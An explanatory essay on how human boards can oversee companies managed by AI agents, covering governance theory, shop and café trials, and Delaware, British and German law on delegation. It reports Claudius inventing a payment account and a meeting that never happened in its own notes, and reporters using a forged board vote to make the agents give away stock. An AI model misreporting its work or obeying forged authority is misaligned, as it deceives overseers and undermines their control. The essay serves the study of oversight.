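# Human Board Oversight of Companies Managed by AI

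## What does a company board do, and what changes when AI agents manage the company?

A board of directors is the group of people legally responsible for directing a company or supervising those who manage it. Until recently, everyone could assume that the managers were people. AI agents are software systems that take a general instruction, make a plan and carry it out with little supervision. They raise the question of whether a human board could supervise managers that decide faster and know more about the business than it does.

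Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent manager to run its purchasing. An agent manager is an AI agent that makes management decisions and carries them out without routine human approval. Between the March and June board meetings, the agent signs 300 supplier contracts. In June the directors get a one-page summary showing total spending, savings against last year and the names of the five largest suppliers. Reading the contracts at half an hour each would take one director 150 hours. The directors ask two questions, accept the answers and move on. Nobody has broken a rule, but it would be hard to tell from the minutes whether the board supervised the purchasing.

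### Shareholders, directors and executives

Shareholders own a company's shares and gain or lose money depending on how it does. In a large company, they are too numerous and scattered to run it themselves, so they elect directors, who appoint a chief executive and other senior managers to run the business day to day. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) describes how power is divided among these groups. Shareholders generally keep a vote on board membership, the choice of auditor, mergers and new issues of stock, and leave other decisions to the board. The board delegates most of its powers to managers, but keeps the power to approve and monitor major policies and to hire, fire and set the pay of top managers.

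The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2025), which is non-binding but endorsed by many governments, gives a longer list of the board's tasks. The board guides strategy, budgets and large acquisitions, oversees risk management, chooses and if necessary replaces the chief executive, and plans for succession. It is also responsible for the integrity of the accounting and reporting systems. Directors should act "on a fully informed basis", which the OECD says good practice takes to mean being satisfied that the company's main information and compliance systems are sound. This does not require them to read every contract. A human purchasing department also signs hundreds of deals that no director sees, so the one-page summary is not in itself a failure, but the directors need some reason to trust whatever produced it.

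A company in the US or the UK has one board, which can include both executives and outside directors, while a German stock corporation must have two. *The Governance System of Germany* (Redenius-Hövermann and Strenger, 2026) describes a management board that runs the company and a supervisory board that appoints and can dismiss the management board's members, sets their pay and must approve major decisions. Nobody may sit on both. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, half of the supervisory board represents employees and trade unions, but the chair, who usually comes from the shareholders' side, can break ties.

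This difference could shrink once agents manage the company. Fama and Jensen expect a single board to include several top managers, because the board learns from each of them what the others are doing. If agents without board seats replace those managers, only outsiders will remain on the board. A British or American board would then look much like a German supervisory board, but without a human management board beneath it.

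### The four steps of a decision

Fama and Jensen break a business decision into four steps. For one of the 300 contracts they might go like this:

- **Initiation**, the making of a proposal. The agent notices that a steel supplier has raised its prices and drafts a deal with a rival.
- **Ratification**, the choice of which proposals go ahead. The agent checks the deal against its spending limit and approves it.
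- **Implementation**, the carrying out. The agent signs and starts ordering steel.
- **Monitoring**, which covers both measuring how the decision-makers performed and rewarding them for it. The directors read their summary in June.

The same people usually handle initiation and implementation, which Fama and Jensen together call *decision management*. Ratification and monitoring make up *decision control*. Their main claim is that organisations whose decision-makers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions survive partly because they separate management from control, so that no individual has exclusive rights over both for the same decision. A board of some kind is at the top of the control side.

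With AI-run management, in which agent managers do most of the work of a company's executives, decision management passes almost entirely to the agents. The board keeps only part of decision control. It still ratifies the few decisions big enough to reach it and monitors management as a whole, which includes choosing and removing the agents. But boards have always delegated many smaller approvals. In a human company, these fall to middle managers, where one approves another's proposal and a third checks the figures. Agents may take over these approvals and checks too, and then the system that proposed a contract may also have approved it and written the report on it.

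*Owners vs executives and decisions vs control* disputes this scheme, arguing that boards make the main strategic decisions themselves and that nobody can control a decision, only its execution and results. The objection about strategy is fair (the OECD gives boards the same role), but it changes little for the contracts. If the board set the purchasing strategy and left the agent to carry it out, the directors would still have to find out whether it did.

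Fama and Jensen think that when one person in a small firm has all the knowledge that matters, it is efficient for that person both to manage and to control the firm, provided that they or someone close to them, such as family, own it and so bear the losses from mistakes. An agent manager with access to every contract, email and invoice could have the same concentration of knowledge in a company of any size. Efficiency would then be a reason to let the agent both make and check every decision, but the usual safeguard would be missing because the agent would not own the company.

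### Tool, manager or director

People use phrases like "AI in the boardroom" for three quite different arrangements.

Human executives can use AI as a tool. For example, a chief executive might ask a model to assess an acquisition, read the answer and then decide. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2026) develops a theory of this case and suggests that executives with such a tool may rely less on their directors' expertise, which would disturb the flow of information between executives and directors. According to *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the directors should decide whether to deploy AI at all, because that decision is part of the board's responsibility for strategy.

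AI can serve as a company's management. *Corporate Management in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Petrin 2019) argued early on that this was feasible and would come sooner than people might think. *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history of the coming years, describes many companies with a human board, some human employees and effectively no human managers between them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026) proposes a legal form for something similar, in which human owners give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which can then bind the company and pass narrower permissions down to subordinate AIs. The problem of the 300 contracts arises when a human board oversees this kind of arrangement.

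AI can also sit on the board. Huseby's *Governance in the Age of AI Leadership* reports that in October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, elected an AI system called SKAI as an independent director with claimed voting rights, whose legal force remains in dispute. Möslein's *Robots in the boardroom* (2025) considers AI systems both as aids to directors and as directors. Adding an AI director does not change who manages the company, and the managers could all still be human. A company could also have an all-human board and no human managers.

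In practice, it is hard to tell when an AI stops being a tool and becomes a manager. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses a model by the economist Zhong in which a decision passes along a chain, and each member may correct an error or add a new one. The member with the highest ratio of the probability of correcting an error to the probability of adding one should decide last. At present that is likely to be a human, but Hadfield and Koh don't consider this inevitable. Better agents could reverse the order or push humans out of the chain. If an executive signs whatever an AI recommends, the company is arguably already close to being managed by AI, even though the job titles haven't changed.

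### How agent managers differ from human ones

A human purchasing chief with a good staff might get through 300 contracts in a quarter, while an agent could perhaps do it in an afternoon. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) points out that monitoring becomes costly when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, and that relying too heavily on human checks would defeat the purpose of using agents. A board that meets every few months will hear of most decisions too late to change them cheaply.

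When AI manages a company, the volume of management work grows along with its speed. Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines copies of a single AI chief executive replacing all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, setting the strategy of every product and answering every customer. The essay is speculative, and Patel is 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work. Still, a human chief executive's work is limited by the hours available, while an AI chief executive's is limited only by computing power.

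Copies of one agent can all make the same mistake. Thirty human buyers who occasionally misread a clause will make different mistakes, many of which will cancel out, whereas thirty copies of an agent may misread it the same way in all 300 contracts. Hadfield and Koh warn of such correlated errors both within and between companies. They give the 2010 "Flash Crash" as a precedent, in which automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. It is also harder to trace which agent did what, because agents can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, as Arbel and colleagues stress. A director who asks in June which agent approved a contract may learn that it ceased to exist in April.

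The board also loses informants. In Fama and Jensen's account, managers learn about their colleagues by working with them, and the board draws on what they know. Managers share this information because their own careers depend on how they compare with one another. Copies of one agent have no such rivalry. Patel expects conflicts of interest inside the firm to disappear, but expects a worse conflict between an AI management that knows everything and outside shareholders who know almost nothing. Arbel and colleagues are less confident that internal conflicts would disappear, and expect AI managers to audit their subordinates closely to avoid losing resources to agents with other goals. Those audits would inform the AI managers, but somebody would still have to bring the results to the directors.

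Boards influence human executives through bonuses, shares and the threat of dismissal, and an executive's next job depends on their performance in the current one. Kolt doubts that much of this carries over to AI agents. Agents do not value money or reputation by default, and giving them self-interest would create the same conflicts of interest that bonuses and shares are meant to reduce. Incentives also would not help when an agent's problem is competence rather than motivation, as it often is.

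*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025), however, argues that AI agents will also acquire reputations through test scores, certificates and, increasingly, performance on the job. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) raises the worry that one agent with a huge lead in reputation could monopolise a market, since it can fill many jobs at once. Such reputations should help a board choose an agent, but it is less clear that they would discipline an agent already in place, unless its training has made it responsive to the prospect of losing the job.

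The supplier of an AI manager can shape its behaviour in a way that no outsider can shape a human chief executive's. An agent's behaviour comes from its training, and Hadfield and Koh note that filters and generally hidden instructions can alter it further. They raise the possibility that a supplier could sell agents that are good at keeping prices above the competitive level, so that the buyers collude without agreeing to. Kolt adds that for-profit companies build the most advanced agents, and that these agents do not by default show undivided loyalty to their users. A board that oversees AI managers therefore has to worry about the supplier too, and may have only a contract with which to control it.

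### Nominal control

The main risk is nominal control, which exists in law or procedure but does not change what management does. The manufacturer's board can still lower the agent's spending limit, stop further contracts or remove the agent. Those powers make no difference if the board never learns enough to want to use them. Economists would say that the board has kept formal authority, the right to decide, but lost real authority, the effective control that often goes to whoever has the information.

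The number of proposals a board refuses is weak evidence of how much influence it has. A competent chief executive sounds out the directors beforehand, drops the ideas they would reject and reshapes others, so a board could approve all 40 proposals it received in a year and still have influence. Fama and Jensen similarly expect that a manager who seems to dominate a company has more often worked skilfully with its control system than suppressed it. They do not measure this, but they add that boards regularly remove executives who had looked dominant.

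A board has real control if management would have acted differently under a board with other views. If the agent passed over a cheap supplier because the directors had ruled out depending on a single country, the board controlled that decision without refusing anything. But the board had only nominal control if the agent would have signed the same 300 contracts under any board, even if the directors made a couple of token refusals on other matters.

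A board may refuse few proposals because managers anticipate its wishes, but this explanation needs more support when the managers are AI agents. A human executive anticipates the board's wishes because the board can end the executive's career. An agent will do so only if its training, instructions or memory contain those wishes in some form. The refusal rate would fall whether an agent learned from past approvals to make better proposals or to describe its proposals more persuasively.

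## How much management have companies handed to AI agents so far?

Companies have let AI agents run an office fridge, a gift shop and a café while the people conducting each trial watched closely. No large company with an ordinary board appears to have handed its management to AI. Boards can still learn from these small trials which decisions the agents made alone, what went wrong and who caught it.

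### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs, a startup that evaluates AI safety, restocked the shop and acted as its wholesaler without telling Claudius.

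Claudius lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free items. After an employee asked why it gave a 25% staff discount when almost all its customers were staff, Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

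Customers could see most of these errors, but one episode would have been much harder for a distant supervisor to untangle. At the end of March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. By the next morning it was promising to make deliveries in person, wearing a blue blazer. When employees pointed out that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting, which never took place, in which security said that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. A director who relied on Claudius's notes to review the shop would have found an explanation for the episode and no sign that it was false.

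Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company switched to newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a constant view of what each item had cost. Claudius could now browse suppliers' websites but still could not pay them, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

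Anthropic also put a second agent, Seymour Cash, above Claudius as its "CEO". Seymour set sales targets and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval. In Fama and Jensen's terms, one agent now initiated decisions and another ratified them. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items by half. But Seymour denied just over 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount would have given up only part. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started to make money despite its CEO.

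Anthropic's explanation is that Seymour and Claudius ran on the same model and so had many of the same blind spots. They sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". They were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. One agent proposed decisions and the other approved them, but this did little good when both missed the same thing. A fixed procedure helped more. Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and its quotes became more realistic.

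People also caught the other serious mistakes. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the employee who reported it as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and another employee had to tell it that it had no authority to hire. During a vote on what to name the new chief executive, Claudius mistakenly declared that an employee called Mihir had won the job, and the project's overseers had to give the post back to Seymour.

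Anthropic later lent the system to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Claudius passed Seymour an official-looking but fake document recording a board vote to suspend Seymour's approval powers and all for-profit sales. Seymour discussed it with Claudius and gave in. Obedience to the board doesn't protect a company if its agents can't tell who the board is, so directors who can halt their agents with a message need a way to prove they sent it. Otherwise, anyone could halt the agents.

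### Andon Market and the Stockholm café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop of its own in San Francisco, Andon Market. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the startup signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna, which also runs on a Claude model, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It monitors the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as, in effect, the shop's chief executive.

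Accounts differ on how much Luna decides alone. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post that Luna wrote 13 days after the opening, describes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. Luna had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art sales on consignment and changes to the staff schedule before any person did. It took broken tools and uncertainties about strategy to "the Board", apparently its supervisors at Andon Labs. But a reporter for the local news site SFGate, quoted by Slashdot, visited in September and wrote that people still had to "rubber stamp" whatever Luna decided.

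Luna wrote its post partly in response to someone who wanted logs separating its decisions from those of humans. It gave examples but no logs, so outsiders have little evidence beyond Luna's own account of how much it manages.

The best-documented decision at Andon Market is the dismissal in August 2026 of a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Stan, Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but went no further. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

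In its April post, Luna had written that it could "technically" fire employees. When a case arose, its supervisors raised the question of firing, approved the answer and acted on it. Fortune (2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes its businesses as having zero human "decision-makers". Yet Andon Labs legally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay, and it does not want anyone's livelihood to depend on an AI's judgement alone. That is a sensible protection, but it means the lab has not fully delegated the power to fire.

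Most of Luna's mistakes have been more ordinary. Within two weeks of the opening, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported trouble with staff schedules and large, unnecessary orders. Luna also repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asks a clerk to pick it up. In an *IEEE Spectrum* interview quoted by Slashdot, the clerk said he sometimes ignores an instruction to check something in the back because it would leave the sales floor unattended. He still thinks Luna is a "decent manager", particularly when staff need time off.

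Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU this was unlikely. By September, $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. At that rate, the money would run out around the spring of 2027, with about two years left on the lease. Luna was still in charge in November, when *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) used the shop to introduce readers to a draft bill on companies with AI managers.

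Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona. Fortune describes a lead agent that acts as chief executive, with other agents under it that handle purchasing, logistics and messages to customers. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offer.

Mona was less successful with food. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week of inventory, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff warned that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas began to display such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports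 that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days in the autumn, and that on many days Mona cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

Some of this is publicity, but a trial can be good marketing and still involve real delegation. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except to market the startup behind it. The suspicion is reasonable, since in September Andon Labs announced Pion, a version of its software that lets other people hand a business over to agents. Delegation is real if the agent's decision takes effect before a person approves it. By that test, Mona's purchasing was probably real delegation, since the eggs and tomatoes arrived. Luna's dismissal of the late worker was not, and neither was Claudius's purchasing in the second phase of Project Vend.

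Andon Labs' profile on the website of Y Combinator, one of its investors, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage" and sets the goal of organisations that run without them. So far, the startup's own businesses have relied heavily on humans to catch mistakes. Many of those humans were customers, clerks and baristas who could see the goods. Directors would not see the goods themselves, and if agents had taken over the office jobs too, fewer people would be there to tell directors about problems.

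### Skyfall AI's plan to buy a company

Skyfall AI, a startup whose founders earlier sold the AI company Maluuba to Microsoft, wants to put an AI in charge of a business that already has customers and revenue, whereas Luna and Mona started from nothing. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) describes the plan, which Skyfall made public in July 2026. Skyfall would spend at most $1 million on a small online retailer or business software company. Its AI would then set prices, run the marketing, deal with customers' problems and manage the company's money and daily operations. It aims to double revenue within six months and has promised to document the experiment publicly, including any failures.

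Skyfall's technology is meant to simulate thousands of possible decisions and their effects on the business before choosing among them. The founders first tried their AI on the computer game *RollerCoaster Tycoon*, according to Gizmodo's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*.

Humans would keep only the legal and regulatory duties, such as signing the purchase documents, setting up bank accounts and filing taxes. None of these involves checking whether the AI's prices or marketing make sense, so humans could do them all without learning that the AI had run the company badly for three months. Skyfall would own the company and could presumably intervene at any time, but under the plan as reported, nobody has the regular job of deciding when to do so.

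There would also be few employees to warn them. Skyfall's chief executive, Sam Pasupalak, told BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* that the first target would be run by its owner or have one to five workers, who would receive a "generous departure package". Pasupalak accepts that the AI cannot replace some human skills, such as managing the relationships a business depends on. In a company that small, the departing workers may be the ones with those relationships.

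Skyfall had not yet bought a company when these reports appeared in July. The six months cannot end before January 2027, so the plan is not yet evidence that an AI can run an established business.

### How many agents can one person direct?

Software developers have gone further than shopkeepers in directing several agents at once. Osmani wrote in *The Code Agent Orchestra* (March 2026) that most developers had gone in six months from working with a single AI assistant, reviewing its output as they went, to managing teams of agents. In a more extreme example from Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), dozens of agents under one researcher wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

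That ratio would appeal to a company that wanted fewer managers, but it depends on the kind of work. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so the researcher did not have to read it all to know it was right. Nothing comparable can check whether a supplier contract is a good deal. A purchasing director with dozens of agents could start as much work as the researcher did, but would have to judge far more of it personally or accept it on trust.

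Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The figure does not measure how much help each change needed, and a single sentence of guidance might count the same as a day's work. Code is easier to test than most business decisions, so the share of management decisions that need a human would probably be higher if people took the same care over them.

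Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes AI agents working around the clock in every function of Rakuten, the Japanese internet group, and closing issues roughly ten times faster than before. But Rakuten keeps taking on more tasks, and its progress depends increasingly on people to judge the results. Anthropic sells the model and published this as a customer story, so the tenfold figure deserves some caution. The growing dependence on human judgement is more credible, because reporting it does not help to sell agents.

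### Large companies

Rakuten, a large company, uses agents throughout its business. According to the account, agents handle tasks and people judge the results. Nothing in it suggests that agents have replaced Rakuten's executives.

An executive title is also weak evidence of how much management a company has handed to AI. NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese gaming company, made an AI-powered "virtual executive" called Tang Yu the rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. PYMNTS lists this among earlier attempts that fell short. A company can give software any title it likes, and the appointment shows little about which decisions Tang Yu could make without a person's approval.

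There is no known case of an ordinary board supervising AI-run management in a large company. The closest thing to a board in these trials has been the staff of Andon Labs and Anthropic, who are unusually well placed to supervise. According to Luna's answers in a Sherwood News interview, Andon Labs handles all the computing and back-end systems that Luna runs on, and Luna cannot see every detail of them. Its supervisors can therefore inspect or change the system without Luna's cooperation. If a manufacturer rents its purchasing agent from a supplier, its directors would probably have to ask the supplier or the agent for information or changes.

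## Which decisions must human directors keep, and which should they reserve?

A board can delegate most of a company's management. The manufacturer's board could probably hand its purchasing to an agent manager without breaking any rule about delegation. Only a few decisions must stay with the directors, and these differ between Delaware, Britain and Germany. Lawmakers did not write these rules with AI managers in mind, so a careful board would add its own reserved matters, which are decisions that management may not take without the board's approval.

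### Delaware

Many of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141(a) of the state's corporation law requires a company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. The words "under the direction of" allow directors to delegate management to others and oversee them.

Subsection (b) of the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being, so a Delaware company could not copy the Kazakh fund that elected an AI director. The next section, on officers such as the chief executive, has no such requirement, but an AI still might not qualify as an officer because the law gives AI systems no legal personality. A company can instead give an AI agent an officer's work without the title. It would still need officers to sign stock certificates and keep the minutes, so it might have one or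 two human officers with very little to do.

Only a few decisions have to go to the full board. Directors may form committees and give them most of the board's powers. In companies founded since July 1996, however, no committee may change the bylaws, or approve or recommend most matters that legally require a shareholder vote, such as a merger. If a committee of directors can't make these decisions, an agent manager presumably can't either.

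### Delegation and abdication

Beyond that short list, a Delaware board may delegate its powers unless the transfer is so complete that the board no longer directs or supervises the company, which is called abdication. The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Grimes v. Donald* (1996). DSC Communications, a telecommunications company, had made its chief executive, James Donald, responsible for its "general management" under a contract that could run until he was 75. If he decided in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably, he could treat himself as dismissed and collect bonuses and his salary, then over $650,000 a year, for the rest of the term. A shareholder, Grimes, argued that the directors had given away their power to direct the company.

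The court accepted that shareholders can sue over abdication, but dismissed the claim. Under its test, taken from the 1956 case *Abercrombie v. Davies*, directors abdicate if an arrangement takes away, in a very substantial way, their duty to use their own best judgement on management matters. Expense alone rarely meets that test. In the court's example, a company that has decided to make bricks is less free to make bottles, but its directors have not abdicated.

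The cost can still be too high. In 2023 a judge let a claim proceed against Masimo, whose chief executive could receive up to $1 billion if two directors were replaced. An agent manager needs no severance pay, but its supplier might demand a termination fee. After these two cases, a large company could probably agree to a fee of several million dollars, but not one so large that the board would never dare to pay it.

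A 1997 casino case, described by Vice Chancellor Laster in *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (2024), is closer to AI-run management. A company whose only asset was a casino gave a management firm "uninterrupted control" of the operation. The firm needed the board's approval for the annual budget and for any debt more than $1 million above it, but the board could not unreasonably withhold either approval. To end the contract, the board first needed a lawyer's opinion that keeping it would breach the directors' duties. The judge in the 1997 case allowed a shareholder's challenge to proceed, mainly because this last term left the decision to a lawyer.

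In a 1992 case from the same survey, a board had hired a firm to manage the company's investments but could cancel the contract at any time. The court rejected the challenge. Together, the two cases suggest that the right to take power back matters more than how much power the board hands over. A board might lawfully give agent managers nearly all of a company's operations if it could dismiss them at will. Neither case involved a board that held this right but had nobody else to run the business.

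For the biggest decisions, a board needs more than the right to dismiss its agent. In 1969 a court struck down a resolution that let two officers decide whether and on what terms to sell all of a company's assets, as long as they got a minimum price. The officers' idea of the company's best interest might have differed from the board's. A board could therefore tell an agent to buy steel whenever the price falls below $900 a tonne, but it could not tell the agent to sell the company to anyone who offers $500 million.

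Directors can also abdicate by doing nothing. Laster cites a 2003 Disney ruling in which the court let a claim proceed because the board had allegedly left decisions about an executive's pay to the chief executive. This is probably the closest the abdication cases come to nominal control, but most of those cases concern a single important decision that the directors ignored. The manufacturer's directors read their summary and asked two questions, so a shareholder would struggle to prove that they had abdicated.

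### The Moelis litigation

Laster's own case was about a shareholder's power over a board. The day before the investment bank Moelis & Company went public, it signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, that required the board to get his written consent for eighteen categories of action, covering almost everything it could do. In February 2024 Laster held that this breached section 141(a) because the founder was directing the company. The company argued that he could only block decisions, not make them, but Laster replied by quoting the legal scholar Stephen Bainbridge: "the power to review is the power to decide."

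A board that oversees agents would have the power to review their proposals, as Ken Moelis did at the bank he had founded. But Moelis knew his bank, and directors who cannot judge the agents' proposals may have little real say in what is decided.

The state legislature responded within months. Section 122(18), in force since August 2024, lets a company promise its shareholders by contract that it will not take certain actions without their consent. According to the official summary of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024), this rule does not cover management contracts, which remain subject to section 141(a) and to the cases on excessive delegation, including *Grimes* and the casino case. Section 122(5), in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II. Powers*, now applies section 141(a) to any delegation to an "officer or agent".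 A supplier of agent managers therefore could not use the new rule to protect its management contract. It might still get a veto over the board's decisions if it also bought shares and negotiated as a shareholder.

In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision, but only because the lawsuit came too late, and it did not decide whether the agreement breached section 141(a). Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* that the shareholder had waited nine years to sue. The delay would not have mattered if the terms had been void, meaning legally worthless from the start. The court found them voidable instead, because the company could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter, its founding document.

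The court restated this ruling in *BRP Group, Inc. v. Ruby Wagner*, another dispute over consent rights. In June 2026 the Court of Chancery examined the ruling's wider consequences in a decision of more than 100 pages, which LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive into the Definition of Voidable v. Void Corporate* (2026) calls a "mini treatise".

The reversal means that shareholders of an AI-managed company who discover late that its board has signed away too much may have no remedy. There might be an exception for contracts that transfer the board's powers directly to an AI. In *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund*, the court asks whether the company had any lawful way to reach the same result (O'Connell and Lagoumis, 2026). A charter may transfer the board's powers to another "person or persons", but an AI is not a legal person, so perhaps no charter could transfer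 them to it directly. A contract that tried to do so would then be void however long shareholders waited to challenge it. A contract with the AI's supplier would not be void for this reason, because the supplier is a legal person.

### Britain and Germany

British law is less strict than Delaware law about who can be a director. A public company needs at least two directors and a private company at least one, but only one director has to be human. According to the official note on section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* (2006), the others can be any legal person, including a company. An AI could not be a director, but it could make the decisions for a company that serves as one.

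Parliament approved a stricter rule in 2015 requiring all directors to be human, but it is not yet in force, according to Gateley's *Directors disqualification and corporate directors*. Mondaq's *Directors and ECCTA 2023* predicts an exception for British companies whose own directors are all humans with verified identities. Every chain of directors would then end with a human, although that person might still do whatever the AI recommended.

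Section 173 of the Companies Act deals with that problem more directly, by requiring each director to exercise independent judgement. Directors may still follow an agreement the company has properly made that restricts their future choices, or act as the company's constitution allows. The standard constitution for British companies lets directors delegate their powers to whatever "person or committee" they think fit, and take them back. Section 173 therefore probably allows directors to give operations to an agent manager, although the word "person" raises the same doubt as in Delaware.

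The section matters more when the agent's proposals reach the board. A director who votes for all of them breaches the duty unless they have considered each one and agreed with it, but the minutes would look the same either way.

German law keeps humans at two levels. Under section 76 of the Stock Corporation Act, the management board directs the company on its own responsibility, and its members must be natural persons. Agents could replace the managers below that board, but not the board itself. If human control of a German company became nominal, it would probably do so first on the management board. But its members normally work for the company full time, so they have a better chance of noticing this than outside directors who meet a few times a year.

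Section 111(4) of the German Stock Corporation Act prohibits the supervisory board from taking over management. But the company's articles or the supervisory board itself must list types of transactions that need the board's consent. If the supervisory board refuses consent, the management board can appeal to the shareholders, who can overrule the refusal with three-quarters of the votes cast. The law leaves most of the list's content to the company. Delaware and British company law don't require such a list.

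### Can an agent set its own goals?

In 2026 Peter Kahl proposed a general rule that directors may delegate operations but not responsibility for the criteria by which a company frames, prioritises and supervises what it does. He regards this as a premise of existing Delaware law.

In the lower court's decision in *Grimes*, Chancellor Allen wrote that the board must set the company's goals, approve strategies for reaching them and monitor progress. *Where Is the Care in Caremark* (2025) likewise argues that directors are responsible for ensuring that the power they delegate serves the company's purposes.

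Kahl's line is better as advice to directors than as a description of the law, because courts have decided other cases on different grounds. The board that set a minimum price for its assets had supplied a criterion, but its delegation was still invalid. The board that hired the investment firm presumably let the firm decide which investments to favour, yet that delegation was valid because the board could cancel the contract. Since 2024, a Delaware company has also been able to promise a shareholder a veto over its strategy.

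Even as advice, it needs some interpretation once an agent sets its own sub-goals, as any agent that plans must do. Suppose the manufacturer's board tells its purchasing agent to cut costs by 5% without making deliveries less reliable. The agent decides to go from 60 suppliers to 15 to get bulk discounts. It favors suppliers whose stock it can check automatically, and it starts measuring reliability by the share of deliveries that arrived on time in the past 90 days.

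All three choices are criteria of some kind, but Kahl's rule need not prohibit an agent from making them. A rule that did would exclude every useful agent and most human purchasing chiefs. Kahl writes of giving up *responsibility* for the criteria, and directors can remain responsible for criteria they did not write, as long as they can find out what those are and change them. On this reading, the agent could set sub-goals but would have to record them where the board, or someone working for it, could read them.

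The agent should not be allowed to choose the 90-day measure, even if it records the choice. In September, a supplier that fails every winter would look reliable, because the previous 90 days would not include the winter. The directors can judge the move to 15 suppliers by its effect on costs and deliveries, but only if the agent has not also chosen how to measure that effect. A board could therefore let its agents decide how to do their work, while keeping control of the measures it uses to judge them and the rules for when they must report a problem.

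### What should a board reserve?

A board that wanted to direct strategy and leave operations to agents might start with five kinds of decision.

| Reserved matter | Examples at the manufacturer | Reason to reserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The 5% savings target, the measure of reliability, a ban on buying all steel from one country | The agents' other decisions depend on them |
| Capital | The annual budget, large loans, dividends, new shares | A mistake could ruin the company or reduce the shareholders' stake |
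| Mergers and sales of businesses | Buying a rival, selling a factory | They are hard to reverse, and the largest need a board vote anyway |
| Appointing and changing agent managers | Choosing a supplier, switching to a new model, dismissing an agent | A new model may manage quite differently |
| The agents' permissions | Spending limits, access to bank accounts, the power to create other agents | An agent that can raise its own limit effectively has none |

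The first three would be on most lists for a company with human managers. So would the appointment and removal of the chief executive, which Delaware judges treat as a core function of the board. In April 2026 the Court of Chancery upheld the dismissal of the long-serving head of Market Basket, a New England grocery chain. Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026) concludes that strong financial results do not protect an executive from a board that acts in good faith. By the same reasoning, a board should be able to remove a profitable agent because it no longer trusts the agent's reports.

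With agents, the board also has to consider changes that fall short of dismissal. Unlike a human chief executive, an agent can become a different decision-maker overnight, because a supplier can replace the model behind it while its name and job stay the same. Newer models and better tools helped Claudius's shop, but another change could make an agent worse.

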